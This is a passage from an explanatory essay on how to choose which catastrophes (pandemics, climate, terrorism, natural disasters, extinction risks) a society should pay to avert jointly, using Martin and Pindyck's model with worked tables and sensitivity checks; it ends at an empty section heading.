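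The rate for nuclear terrorism averages two very different opinions. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison put the chance of an attack on the United States within ten years at about 50%, which implies a λ of 0.07. Others put it at 5%, which implies 0.005. An attack might kill a million Americans, but most of the assumed loss comes from disrupted trade and the expense of preventing another attack. The 3% cost would cover more intelligence work and inspecting every shipping container that enters the country. For bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck used the same rate and cost but assumed a smaller loss.

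Only the natural disasters have been measured in much detail. Between 1970 and 2008, 196 countries suffered 2,597 disasters, or about one per country every three years. Half were floods, 40% were storms and 10% were earthquakes. The average loss of 1% is a loose reading of the results in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues, 2013). The costs of moving or strengthening buildings are again assumptions.

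The rates also refer to different places. The rates for natural disasters are per country, the rate for nuclear terrorism is for the United States, and the mega-virus and climate threaten the whole world. Together they describe a country with America's risk of nuclear terrorism and an average country's risk of floods. The mismatch could matter a good deal for nuclear terrorism. It hardly affects the natural disasters, because when losses are this small, a threat's contribution to harm is close to its average yearly loss multiplied by η − 1, whether one country bears the loss or many share it.

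With g and δ at 2%, Martin and Pindyck's inputs give these benefits and costs:

| | w (η = 2) | B | K | w (η = 4) | B | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 0.189 | 0.020 | 30.9% | 2.030 | 0.062 |
| Climate | 4.8% | 0.050 | 0.042 | 18.0% | 0.812 | 0.130 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 0.095 | 0.031 | 14.1% | 0.580 | 0.096 |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 0.049 | 0.031 | 7.9% | 0.280 | 0.096 |
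| Floods | 6.1% | 0.065 | 0.020 | 9.6% | 0.356 | 0.062 |
| Storms | 5.1% | 0.053 | 0.020 | 8.2% | 0.293 | 0.062 |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.010 | 2.0% | 0.063 | 0.031 |

Every w is above its τ at both levels of risk aversion, so all seven threats pass the separate test.

### Choosing the set by hand

The screen compares each threat's B/K with the highest hurdle it could face, which is 1 plus the B's of the other six.

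| | B/K (η = 2) | Highest hurdle | B/K (η = 4) | Highest hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 9.27 | 1.32 | 32.5 | 3.38 |
| Climate | 1.21 | 1.46 | 6.23 | 4.60 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3.06 | 1.42 | 6.06 | 4.83 |
| Bioterrorism | 1.58 | 1.46 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| Floods | 3.18 | 1.45 | 5.70 | 5.06 |
| Storms | 2.62 | 1.46 | 4.69 | 5.12 |
| Earthquakes | 1.13 | 1.50 | 2.05 | 5.35 |

At η = 2, five of the seven threats clear their highest hurdles, so society should avert them whatever it does about the other two, climate and earthquakes. With those five averted, the lowest hurdle either remaining threat can face is 1 plus the sum of the five B's, or 1.45. Neither clears it, so society should avert only the five, at a cost of 11.4% of consumption.

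At η = 4, the mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods clear their highest hurdles. Averting these four raises the lowest hurdle for the other three to 4.78. Storms fall just short of it, at 4.69, and bioterrorism and earthquakes fall far short. Society should therefore avert only the first four, at a cost of 10.6% of consumption. Martin and Pindyck reach the same two sets.

### Why climate enters and bioterrorism leaves

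At η = 2, averting a climate catastrophe is worth almost the same as averting bioterrorism, with w's of 4.8% and 4.7%. At η = 4, averting the climate catastrophe is worth more than twice as much. Martin and Pindyck explain that a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, while a bioterrorist attack is more frequent but mild, and that high risk aversion gives far more weight to severe losses.

An average bioterrorist attack raises C^(1−η), the model's measure of harm, by 3.2% at η = 2 and by 10.3% at η = 4. This is about a threefold increase, but the utility cost K of preventing attacks also triples. A climate catastrophe raises harm by 33% at η = 2 and by 300% at η = 4, a ninefold increase, while its K only triples. The hurdle for the other catastrophes rises so much mainly because the benefit of averting the mega-virus grows from 0.19 to 2.03. Climate's ratio of benefit to K rises faster than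 this hurdle, while bioterrorism's rises more slowly.

As η rises from 2, bioterrorism leaves the best set at about 2.3 and climate joins it at about 3.4. Between those values, society should avert neither. Storms leave the set just before η reaches 4.

The case for averting a climate catastrophe at η = 4 depends heavily on the power law's worst outcomes. Only 6% of climate catastrophes in the model reduce consumption by more than half, but they account for 65% of the expected harm from climate at η = 4, compared with 31% at η = 2. If every climate catastrophe reduced consumption by exactly 20%, storms would replace climate in the best set at η = 4. Economists know least about the worst outcomes, because nobody has data on climate losses of more than half of consumption.

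### What the separate test costs

Martin and Pindyck don't report how much society loses by averting all seven threats, but their inputs are enough to work it out. If V is the joint rule's score for the set that society chooses and V* is the score for the best set, the loss is equivalent to a permanent fall in consumption of

1 − (V/V*)^(1/(η−1))

The table applies this formula to several possible choices.

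| Society averts | V (η = 2) | Loss | V (η = 4) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best set | 1.285 | none | 3.418 | none |
| all seven threats | 1.273 | 0.9% | 3.228 | 1.9% |
| the best set for the other value of η | 1.251 | 2.6% | 3.153 | 2.7% |
| the best set without the mega-virus | 1.140 | 11% | 2.089 | 15% |
| nothing | 1.000 | 22% | 1.000 | 34% |

One or two per cent of consumption for ever is a large sum, but averting nothing would cost society about 18 to 25 times as much as averting everything. At η = 2, most of the loss from the separate test comes from paying to avert the climate catastrophe. Adding climate alone would cost society 0.7%, and adding earthquakes alone would cost 0.2%.

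At η = 4, adding storms to the best set lowers V from 3.418 to 3.414, which is equivalent to losing 0.04% of consumption. A slight change in the inputs would bring storms into the set, but adding or dropping a threat close to its hurdle has little effect on welfare, because the benefit of averting it barely differs from the cost. Leaving out the mega-virus, by contrast, is a serious mistake at either value of η.

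A government loses more by choosing the wrong η than by using the separate test. If it is unsure whether η is 2 or 4, it could avert the mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms. It would then lose 0.9% if η is 2 and 0.04% if η is 4. No other set has a smaller worst-case loss across the two values.

### Other values of risk aversion and discounting

Martin and Pindyck also map the best set for η up to 5 and δ up to 8%. Their map contains thirteen different sets, all of which include the mega-virus. The following points come from applying the joint rule to their inputs.

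| | δ = 0 | δ = 2% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.5 | all seven | all but climate | mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms |
| η = 2 | all seven | all but climate and earthquakes | mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms |
| η = 3 | all but earthquakes | mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods |
| η = 4 | no answer | mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods | mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism |

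A lower δ makes protection more valuable because most of the harm it prevents lies far in the future. With η at 2 or below and no discounting, the benefits are so large compared with the costs that all seven threats clear their hurdles. With η in the same range and δ at 5%, society should leave alone exactly the threats that fail the separate test. The separate test gives the right answer in both cases, but it goes wrong when many threats pass it by a modest margin, as they do at δ = 2%.

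The choice has no answer at η = 4 and δ = 0 because welfare is infinitely negative. At δ = 2%, welfare becomes infinitely negative once η reaches about 4.3, which is within Martin and Pindyck's range of 2 to 5.

### Climate since 2015

At η = 2, the best set narrowly excludes climate. It would include climate if a climate catastrophe came every 210 years instead of every 250, if the average loss were a little over 22% instead of 20%, or if averting it cost 3.4% of consumption instead of 4%.

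The estimated cost of averting climate change now looks high. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would cost 1.3 to 2.7% of world GDP in 2050. That goal is close to the 450 parts per million that Martin and Pindyck had in mind. At a cost of 2%, climate belongs in the best set at both levels of risk aversion, and at η = 2 society should avert everything except earthquakes.

But the arrival rate also looks high. In 2021, the IPCC's best estimates of warming late this century were 2.7°C with intermediate emissions and 4.4°C with very high ones. A 20% chance of at least 5°C within 50 or 60 years is hard to reconcile with those figures. If we halve λ and leave the cost at 4%, storms replace climate in the best set at η = 4. If we halve both λ and the cost, the two best sets are the same as in 2015.

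The average loss is the least settled of the three inputs. Economists' estimates of the damage from about 3°C of warming range from a few per cent of output to well over 20%. If the higher estimates are right, less than 5°C of warming would be enough for a catastrophe in Martin and Pindyck's sense, and both λ and the average loss should be higher. At η = 4, even a slightly higher average loss brings the model close to the point where the harm becomes infinite, so the joint rule can't be used to make the choice until the loss is better known.

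### Pandemics since 2015

The mega-virus would stay in the best set even if its inputs changed a great deal. With the assumed severity, it belongs there as long as one arrives at least every 325 years or so. The cost of averting it could also rise from 2% of consumption to 13% at η = 2, or to nearly 16% at η = 4, without removing it from the set, so the missing cost estimate is less worrying than it seems.

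However, Martin and Pindyck's assumed death toll is high by historical standards. At the worldwide death rate from pandemics over the past century or so, the mega-virus still belongs in the best set of catastrophes to avert, but at the American rate it is borderline. A country that expected its pandemic death rate to resemble America's past rate would have little reason to make pandemics its first priority.

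The best set at η = 2 stays the same if a mega-virus strikes once every 25 years, the rate in Martin and Pindyck's later high-risk case. At η = 4, the model produces no result if a mega-virus strikes more often than about once every 34 years.

Converting deaths into lost consumption affects the size of the benefits more than the choice of which catastrophes to avert. If an analyst counts the deaths directly, the joint rule is only approximate, but it selects the same two sets as before. The loss from averting nothing falls to 18% at η = 2 and falls much more sharply at η = 4, from 34% to about 11%. The separate test still loses about 1.9% at η = 4, so the interdependence accounts for a larger share of the possible loss.

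### Terrorism and natural disasters since 2015

Nuclear terrorism belongs in the best set if λ is above about 0.018 at η = 2, or about 0.03 at η = 4. The average of the two opinions was well above both. No attack has occurred in the 22 years since Allison's forecast, which is about four times as likely under the lower opinion as under the higher one. If we gave the two opinions equal weight in 2004, we should now favour the lower one by about four to one. The average λ then falls to about 0.0175, and nuclear terrorism drops out of the best set at both levels of risk aversion, though only just at η = 2.

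This simple calculation ignores any changes in the danger since 2004, but it shows how little support the original rate has. The result for bioterrorism is even less secure, because Martin and Pindyck set its rate equal to that of nuclear terrorism. With a λ of 0.0175 for both, bioterrorism would fail the separate test at η = 2.

For natural disasters, the weak assumption is that losses last for ever. Cavallo and colleagues compared each country struck by a large disaster with a weighted combination of similar countries that had not had one. They found lasting output losses only after extremely large disasters, and traced that result to two cases followed by political revolutions. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, identifies the countries as Iran and Nicaragua. An earlier version of the paper, *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2010), reports that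 even the largest disasters had no significant effect on growth after controlling for the revolutions.

The 28% loss that Martin and Pindyck cite for the worst 1% of disasters therefore comes largely from two revolutions, which flood defences might not have prevented. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove there was no loss, and uninsured damage may well last. But the average permanent loss could easily be below 1%. If it were 0.5%, the best set of catastrophes to avert would no longer include storms at η = 2 or floods at η = 4. If it were zero, society should avert none of the three natural disasters, and its decisions about the other four threats would stay the same.

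### Constant rates, known rates and a single consumer

In the model, climate catastrophes recur at a constant rate. This describes them poorly and inflates the benefit of averting them. If a climate catastrophe could strike only once, w for climate would fall from 4.8% to 4.0% at η = 2 and from 18.0% to 10.4% at η = 4. The B's would no longer add exactly, but comparing the sets directly gives the same two choices. The effect of a rising rate is harder to judge because it depends on how fast the risk grows and whether society can still act later.

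Martin and Pindyck also treat every arrival rate as known. Averaging two opinions about nuclear terrorism into one rate hides the possibility that the danger is permanently high. At η = 4, w is 13% if λ is known to be 0.0375, the unrounded average, but nearly 20% if λ is equally likely to be 0.07 or 0.005. The uncertainty raises w this much because the higher rate would bring a society already facing six other threats close to infinite harm. Once society has averted the mega-virus, climate and flood catastrophes, the same uncertainty raises w only from 3.9% to 4.3% of remaining consumption. Uncertainty about a threat's rate can therefore make that threat look urgent mainly because the others remain.

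Assuming a single representative consumer probably biases the comparison against averting natural disasters. The model treats a flood that cuts a country's consumption by 1% as if everyone lost 1%, which raises harm by about 1% at η = 2 and 3% at η = 4. If the flood instead halved the consumption of 2% of people and spared everyone else, the total loss would be the same, but harm would rise by 2% at η = 2 and 14% at η = 4. If losses from all three kinds of natural disaster were concentrated this way, earthquakes would join the best set at η = 2.

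Insurance or public relief could spread these losses and remove much of the difference, probably at a lower cost than rebuilding a coastline. Neither would help much against a mega-virus or a climate catastrophe that strikes everyone at once. When losses are concentrated, a government should compare prevention with compensation before entering the cost of prevention in the joint rule.

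## Partial measures, shared measures and threats that trigger one another

As stated, the joint rule assumes that each programme removes one threat completely and does not affect the others. Few real measures do that. Inspecting some of the containers that enter a country would stop some nuclear attacks, faster vaccines would help against both natural pandemics and bioterrorism, and a measure against one danger can make another worse. An analyst can apply the rule to all of these if they know how much each measure changes each threat's arrival rate. The rule needs more adjustment when one catastrophe can set off another.

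### Removing part of a threat

Suppose mega-viruses arrive at random at a rate of 0.02 a year, and a coin toss labels each one red or blue. Red and blue mega-viruses then each arrive at random at a rate of 0.01 a year, independently of each other. A measure that halves the overall arrival rate has the same effect on welfare as one that stops every red mega-virus and no blue ones.

In the same way, cutting any threat's arrival rate by a fraction p amounts to removing a separate threat with arrival rate pλ and the same range of losses. The smaller threat contributes pa to harm instead of a, so the benefit of removing it is pa/D, or

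B(p) = pB

Martin and Pindyck call this Result 6. Converting back to willingness to pay gives

w(p) = 1 − (1 + pB)^(1/(1−η))

Halving a threat is worth more than half as much as removing it. In the seven-threat example with η = 2, removing the mega-virus has a B of 0.189 and a w of 15.9%, while halving it has a B of 0.095 and a w of 8.6%. At η = 4, removing it is worth 30.9% of consumption and halving it 20.8%, or two thirds as much. This is because the two halves count as separate threats, and the w's for averting threats individually sum to more than the w for averting them together.

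Some measures make catastrophes milder instead of rarer. Result 6 doesn't cover these, but the benefit is still the fall in a divided by D. Suppose faster vaccines halved the average loss from a mega-virus, from a sixth of consumption to a twelfth, without changing the arrival rate. Under the power law, β would rise from 5 to 11, and a would fall by 60% at η = 2 and by 75% at η = 4. Halving the severity is therefore worth more than halving the frequency, because it also makes the worst outcomes much less likely. The w for halving the severity is 10.2% at η = 2 and 26.5% at η = 4.

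An analyst can enter a partial measure in the joint rule like any other programme, with its own cost and a benefit of pB. If a government can cut a threat by 20% at one cost and by a further 30% at another, but can do nothing about the remaining 50%, Martin and Pindyck treat the threat as three separate ones with 20%, 30% and 50% of the original arrival rate, and the third remains as a background risk.

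A threat that is too expensive to remove can still be worth reducing. At η = 2, the best set excludes climate, because removing that threat costs 4% of consumption and is worth at most 3.4% once society averts the five threats in the set. Halving the climate threat would be worth up to 1.7%. The cheapest emission cuts come first, so if halving the threat costs less than it is worth, society should do that and stop there.

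### Choosing how much of each threat to remove

If society can choose any p between 0 and 1 for each threat, the answer depends on how the cost rises with p. Martin and Pindyck's benchmark is that cutting a threat by p and then by q costs the same as cutting it by p + q at once. They give the example of a virus that could come from goats or chimpanzees, where a government can fund research on either animal or both. Under this assumption,

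τ(p) = 1 − (1 − τ)^p

Let k be the logarithm of 1 + K. Society then wants to make

log(1 + the sum of the pB's) − the sum of the pk's

as large as possible. Each threat has a fixed ratio of benefit to cost, B/k, and the hurdle is 1 plus the sum of the pB's. Society should remove a threat completely if its ratio is above the hurdle and leave it alone if its ratio is below. It should remove only part of a threat if the ratio exactly equals the hurdle. Since two threats would share the same ratio only by coincidence, society should partly reduce at most one threat and treat the rest as all or nothing.

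The answer is simple to find. Society starts with the threat that has the highest B/k and increases protection against it, which raises the hurdle. If it removes that threat completely before the hurdle reaches the next threat's B/k, it moves on to the next threat. It stops when the hurdle reaches the B/k of the threat it is working on.

In the earlier example of a cheap threat (B = 8, K = 0.4) and an expensive one (B = 36, K = 4), removing only the expensive one was best and gave a V of 7.4. The answer changes if society can choose how much of each threat to remove. The cheap threat now comes first, because its B/k is higher (23.8 against 22.4). Removing it raises the hurdle to 9. Society should then remove 37% of the expensive threat, at which point the hurdle reaches 22.4. This raises V from 7.4 to 8.8. At η = 4, the improvement is worth about 6% of consumption, and the partial programme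 costs 18% of consumption instead of 42%.

For the seven threats, allowing partial measures makes almost no difference under the benchmark. At η = 2, the best plan is still to remove the same five threats completely. At η = 4, the best plan adds about a fifth of the protection against storms, a gain of about 0.002% of consumption.

However, the all-or-nothing pattern is sensitive to the cost function. In the example of one large threat and two smaller ones, removing the large threat costs a third of consumption. Halving it would cost 18.4% under the benchmark and 16.7% if cost is proportional to p, as Aurland-Bredesen assumes. Nobody could estimate costs precisely enough to distinguish these two figures. Yet society should remove both smaller threats and 27% of the large one under the benchmark, but partly reduce all three under proportional costs.

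### When the last part of a threat is the most expensive

Complete protection is often impossible. Martin and Pindyck also consider costs that are almost zero for the first small reduction and rise without limit as p approaches 1. With such costs, society should partly reduce every threat. It should stop adding protection against each one when the benefit of a little more, divided by the extra k it takes, equals the hurdle, which is the same for all threats.

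Suppose, for illustration, that η = 2 and that each halving of a threat's remaining arrival rate takes 1% of consumption, for all seven threats. Unlike in the case above, the first small reduction isn't almost free, so some threats may not be worth reducing at all. The table compares the best joint plan with the reductions that seven separate teams would recommend if each assumed that society would do nothing about the other six threats.

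| | Reduction in the joint plan | Reduction if judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 89% | 91% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 79% | 83% |
| Floods | 69% | 77% |
| Storms | 63% | 72% |
| Climate | 60% | 70% |
| Bioterrorism | 59% | 69% |
| Earthquakes | 0% | 0% |

When threats can be partly averted, their interdependence means somewhat less protection against most of them, rather than leaving some out entirely. Society would lose only about 0.3% of consumption by following the separate recommendations, because each team errs only on the last and least valuable part of its programme. When the choice was all or nothing, society lost 0.9% by averting every threat that passed the separate test.

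Other programmes have the opposite cost pattern. A vaccine factory costs a great deal before it makes its first dose, but doubling its output may cost little more. Martin and Pindyck's conditions for the best p don't apply to such costs, so an analyst should treat a few possible factory sizes as alternatives and use the joint rule to compare them.

Society can also build up protection over time instead of fixing it at the start. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) models this with η = 2 and two kinds of pollution, each of which raises the chance of its own catastrophe as it accumulates. Society divides its income between consumption and cutting emissions, and eliminating either kind of emission takes half of its income. If society faces only the milder threat, it eventually spends 40% of its income on it. If it also faces a second threat, whose pollution does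 ten times as much expected harm per unit, it eventually spends 50% on eliminating those emissions and only 30% on the milder threat. As under the benchmark cost function, society removes one threat completely and reduces the other.

Tsur and Zemel also find that the effect can go the other way. When they add a second threat identical to the first, spending on each threat rises if the threats are mild and falls if they are severe. A second threat makes the future more dangerous, which favours spending more on protection, but dealing with both leaves less to consume. The effect of lower consumption is larger when protection already takes most of society's income. The spending levels come from assumed inputs and are far higher than any government would consider, so only the directions of change are informative.

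### Measures that act on several threats

Because each threat contributes its own term to D, a measure that changes several arrival rates changes D by the sum of its effects. Its benefit is therefore

B of the measure = the sum, over all threats, of (fraction by which the measure reduces the threat) × (B of the threat)

If the measure makes a threat more frequent, its term has a minus sign. Suppose a vaccine programme halves the arrival rate of mega-viruses and cuts that of bioterrorist attacks by 30%. At η = 2, its B is

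0.5 × 0.189 + 0.3 × 0.049 = 0.109

which corresponds to a w of 9.8%. This is the most the programme could cost if society averted nothing else. If society also averts nuclear terrorism, floods and storms, the hurdle is 1.21 and the limit falls to 8.3%.

Martin and Pindyck get the same result by merging threats. If one policy would stop both nuclear and biological attacks, they treat the two as a single threat, terrorism, whose arrival rate is the sum of the two rates and whose losses are a mixture of the two kinds. The framework also covers projects that make good events more likely, such as basic research, so an analyst can add a measure's useful side effects to its B.

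A threat that isn't worth averting through a separate programme can become worth averting if it shares measures with another programme. At η = 4, society should avert nuclear terrorism but not bioterrorism, which costs 3% of consumption to avert on its own. However, both programmes rely on surveillance and intelligence, which society would already have paid for to avert nuclear terrorism. Extending the nuclear programme to cover biological attacks would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 1.9% of consumption.

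Averting one catastrophe can do net harm if it makes another more frequent. At η = 2, a programme that removed the climate threat would do more harm than good if it made mega-viruses 27% more frequent, even if it cost nothing. At η = 4 the threshold is 40%, but a 50% increase in mega-viruses would by itself make harm infinite, because D is already so close to zero.

### Two measures against the same threat

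The B's of two measures add only if the measures stop different catastrophes. Suppose screening travellers would halve the number of mega-viruses that spread, and so would a vaccine factory. Adding their B's would imply that together they remove the threat, which is true only if the factory stops exactly the viruses that screening misses.

| At η = 2, the two measures stop | Mega-viruses prevented | Joint B | Joint w |
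|---|---|---|---|
| the same viruses | 50% | 0.095 | 8.6% |
| viruses independently of each other | 75% | 0.142 | 12.4% |
| different viruses | 100% | 0.189 | 15.9% |

If the measures work independently, the factory stops half of the viruses that screening misses, or a quarter of the total. This overlap and the hurdle separately reduce what the factory is worth. On its own, the factory is worth up to 8.6% of consumption. With screening in place, it is worth 7.9% if the two measures stop different viruses, but only 4.1% if they work independently.

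Some measures, by contrast, do little without each other. A system that detects a new virus within days prevents little if nobody can make a vaccine, and a vaccine factory is of little use if nobody finds the virus until it has spread. The analyst should estimate the joint reduction from the pair and enter the pair in the joint rule as a third option, alongside each measure on its own.

### When one catastrophe triggers another

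All of these results assume that catastrophes strike independently. But one catastrophe can make another more likely, for instance if a war destroys the hospitals and laboratories needed to contain an epidemic.

Suppose catastrophe 1 immediately triggers catastrophe 2 with probability q. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average factors by which the two catastrophes multiply C^(1−η), the measure of harm. Averting catastrophe 1 then raises D by

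a₁ + λ₁ × q × m₁ × (m₂ − 1)

The second term is the additional harm from cases of catastrophe 2 that catastrophe 1 triggers. Averting catastrophe 1 prevents these cases, and so does a programme that stops every case of catastrophe 2. If society averts both, the term counts only once, so the joint benefit is smaller than the sum of the two B's.

Suppose that half of all climate catastrophes (an arbitrary figure) trigger a mega-virus, with the total number of mega-viruses unchanged. At η = 2, B for climate rises from 0.050 to 0.076, and w from 4.8% to 7.1%. Climate still doesn't join the best set, because society is already averting mega-viruses, including those that a climate catastrophe would trigger, so averting climate catastrophes as well adds no more than before.

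The answer changes if nothing can be done about mega-viruses. With nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms averted, the hurdle is 1.26. If climate change can't trigger other threats, its B/K is 1.21, which is below the hurdle, so society should leave it alone. If it can, the ratio rises to 1.83 and society should avert it. A threat's ability to trigger others therefore matters most when society can't protect itself against those others directly.

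### Linked tipping points in the climate

Economists have studied linked catastrophes mainly in the climate system. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of that system, such as an ice sheet, shifts to a different state. Passing one tipping point can make passing others more likely. Most of the research measures how these links affect the social cost of carbon (the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide) or the best carbon tax.

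*Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, a 2014 draft by Lemoine and Traeger, adds three tipping points to the DICE model. The first raises the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 5°C. The second halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, and the third makes damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Society doesn't know which temperature triggers each one, but it learns as the world warms without triggering them. The tipping points are linked because the first two cause more warming, which brings the others closer.

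With no tipping points, the best carbon tax in 2015 is $5.70 a tonne. On their own, the three tipping points raise it by $1.50, $1.10 and $2.40. Together they raise it to about $11, an increase 5% larger than the sum of the separate increases. By 2050 the joint increase is 30% larger than the sum.

Lemoine and Traeger note that without links the joint increase should be smaller than the sum, because cutting emissions is a shared measure. A tax that helps to avoid one tipping point also helps to avoid the other two. The links more than make up for this, so their effect is larger than the 5%. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also finds that accounting for the tipping points nearly doubles today's tax, lowers peak warming under the best policy by about 1°C, and raises the cost of delaying that policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

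*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) directly links five tipping points in a version of DICE: collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. The yearly chance of each depends on temperature and on which of the others have already happened. The strength of each link comes from a survey of climate scientists.

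The social cost of carbon is $15 a tonne in their basic model. Changing the assumed attitudes to risk and time raises it to $36, and adding five unlinked tipping points raises it to $109. Linking the tipping points adds $7, or about 6%, for a total of $116. With the most pessimistic estimates of the links, the total is $121.

An effect that is small on average can be large after a catastrophe has occurred. In single runs of Cai and colleagues' model, the cost of carbon jumps when the Greenland ice sheet is lost, because the loss makes the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the most damaging event, much more likely. If the Atlantic circulation then collapses, the cost falls sharply, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the worst damage. Martin and Pindyck's model has no such changes, because its catastrophes arrive at constant rates. A government facing linked threats should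 therefore choose again after each catastrophe.

These estimates depend heavily on assumed damages. Cai and colleagues assume that each tipping point eventually reduces world output by between 5% and 15%, and they call this their most problematic input. Varying the damages and how quickly they develop gives a cost of carbon between $50 and $166. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues combined earlier studies of eight tipping points and found a much smaller effect. In their main estimate, tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a 10% chance that they more than double it. They think most of their figures are too low, partly because the earlier studies left out some of the links.

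Cai and colleagues also cite Martin and Pindyck for the claim that other dangers, such as pandemics, should make society willing to pay more to avoid tipping points. Their main calculation doesn't support this, because it uses a value of about 0.67 for σ, the dislike of changes over time, and the effect reverses when σ is below 1.

More recent research on the physical links helps explain why they add so little to the cost of carbon today. *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026) models eight parts of the climate system, plus El Niño, as a network. Each part is either healthy or degraded, and its yearly chance of collapse rises or falls when others degrade. Overall, the links make the climate less stable, but mostly after 2100 and under high emissions. Harm that far off counts for little in an economic model with ordinary discounting.

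Some links are protective. Bara and colleagues cite research in which a weaker Atlantic circulation cools Greenland, and other work in which meltwater from West Antarctica may help stabilise the circulation. Scientists disagree about whether some links are harmful or protective. The network relies partly on the same survey of experts that Cai and colleagues used, so the two models are not independent evidence of how strong the links are. Neither model covers links between different kinds of threat, such as war and disease, for which there is no comparable survey.

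### Remedies that create risks

A remedy can link two previously independent threats. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Martin and Pindyck note that some economists consider investing in geoengineering the best way to avert a climate catastrophe. But the particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the flights for long enough, most of the warming the particles had held back would arrive within a decade or two, while society was still recovering. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra described this danger in *Double catastrophe* (2013).

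Suppose geoengineering removes the climate threat at no cost, but some mega-viruses interrupt it and the sudden warming then does as much damage as a climate catastrophe. At η = 2, the triggering formula implies that the programme would do more harm than good if more than 16% of mega-viruses interrupted it. At η = 4, the limit is 8%. The limits are this low because mega-viruses are five times as frequent as climate catastrophes in the seven-threat example, and because the warming would strike people whom the virus had already made poorer.

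The risk of interruption may be much lower than that. Parker and Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that countries could keep spare equipment in several places and would have months to restart before temperatures rose much. Protection against pandemics would also help by removing one cause of interruption. In this case, averting one threat makes the remedy for another more valuable, the reverse of the usual effect when η is above 1.

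Keeping nuclear warheads to deflect asteroids raises a similar problem, because it could slow disarmament or make rival powers suspicious. Governments could deflect most of the dangerous asteroids by crashing spacecraft into them. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid this way in 2022. But a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a very large asteroid or one discovered late. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the United States was keeping some warhead components it would otherwise have dismantled, until officials decided whether they might be needed against asteroids.

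An asteroid a kilometre wide strikes the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years, so a programme that used nuclear explosives to remove the threat completely would prevent about two impacts per million years. Suppose a nuclear war would do as much harm as such an impact and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The programme would then do more harm than good if it raised that chance above 1.0002%. If it lowered the chance by more than 0.0002 percentage points, perhaps because nuclear powers had to cooperate on it, its main benefit would be reducing the risk of war. Baum examined the trade-off in *Risk–Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019) and could not determine whether the programme would make conflict more or less likely.

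The comparison changes once astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth, because an impact is then almost certain. If the discovery would come decades before the impact, a government could wait for it before preparing any explosives. Better telescopes make such early warning more likely without giving any country a reason to keep warheads. AI, which could cause a catastrophe as well as help prevent others, is harder to hold in reserve because companies are already developing it for other reasons.

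## Threats that could end humanity

The catastrophes considered so far leave survivors, who are poorer or fewer. A terminal catastrophe, such as a war or an epidemic that kills everyone, leaves nobody for other catastrophes to harm. Averting one terminal threat is therefore worth less if another is likely to kill everyone anyway. Averting one also makes it more valuable to avert the next, which is the reverse of the usual effect for recoverable threats.

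### Two even chances of extinction

Suppose humanity faces two independent threats this century, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one threat raises it to 50%, and removing both raises it to 100%. The first removal adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 50, so removing both adds three times as much as removing one.

If two independent threats have probabilities p₁ and p₂, removing the first raises the chance of survival by p₁(1 − p₂). The value of removing one threat therefore depends little on the other when the probabilities are small. With two threats of 10% each, removing one raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, and removing the other raises it to 100%, so the second removal adds 10 percentage points compared with 9 for the first.

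Judging each programme separately can lead a government to reject programmes that are worthwhile together. Suppose a future that is certain to happen is worth 100, and each programme costs 30, which people pay before they know whether they will survive. If humanity has an even chance of surviving each of two independent threats, doing nothing is worth 25. Removing one threat is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so a government that considered either programme alone would reject it. Removing both is worth 100 − 60 = 40.

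This result depends on when people pay. Removing either threat doubles the chance of survival. If the cost instead falls only on survivors, as a share of their welfare, each removal is worth giving up to half of that welfare, whether or not the other threat remains, so the separate test works.

### Two hazards that continue every year

Most discussions of extinction concern risks that continue from year to year. Suppose each year of human life has the same value, society discounts the future at 1% a year, and two threats each have a 0.2% chance of ending humanity in any year. Over a century, either threat alone has about an 18% chance of doing so.

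A terminal hazard reduces the weight of later years in the same way as discounting, because people may not be there to enjoy them. The value of the future, measured in years, is

1/(δ + h)

where δ is the discount rate and h is the sum of the terminal hazards.

| Terminal threats that remain | δ + h | Value of the future | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.4% | 71.4 years | |
| one | 1.2% | 83.3 years | 16.7% |
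| none | 1.0% | 100 years | 20% |

Averting the first threat adds 11.9 years, and averting the second adds 16.7. The formula resembles the earlier one for total harm, 1/D. Averting a recoverable threat raises D, and each further increase removes less harm, whereas averting a terminal threat lowers δ + h, and each further reduction adds more value.

The discount rate determines how much removing one threat increases the benefit of removing the other. At 2% a year, removing the first threat raises the value of the future by 9.1%, and removing the second raises it by a further 10%, so the two benefits are almost independent. At 0.1%, removing the first raises the value by 67%, and removing the second then triples it.

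### Competing causes of death

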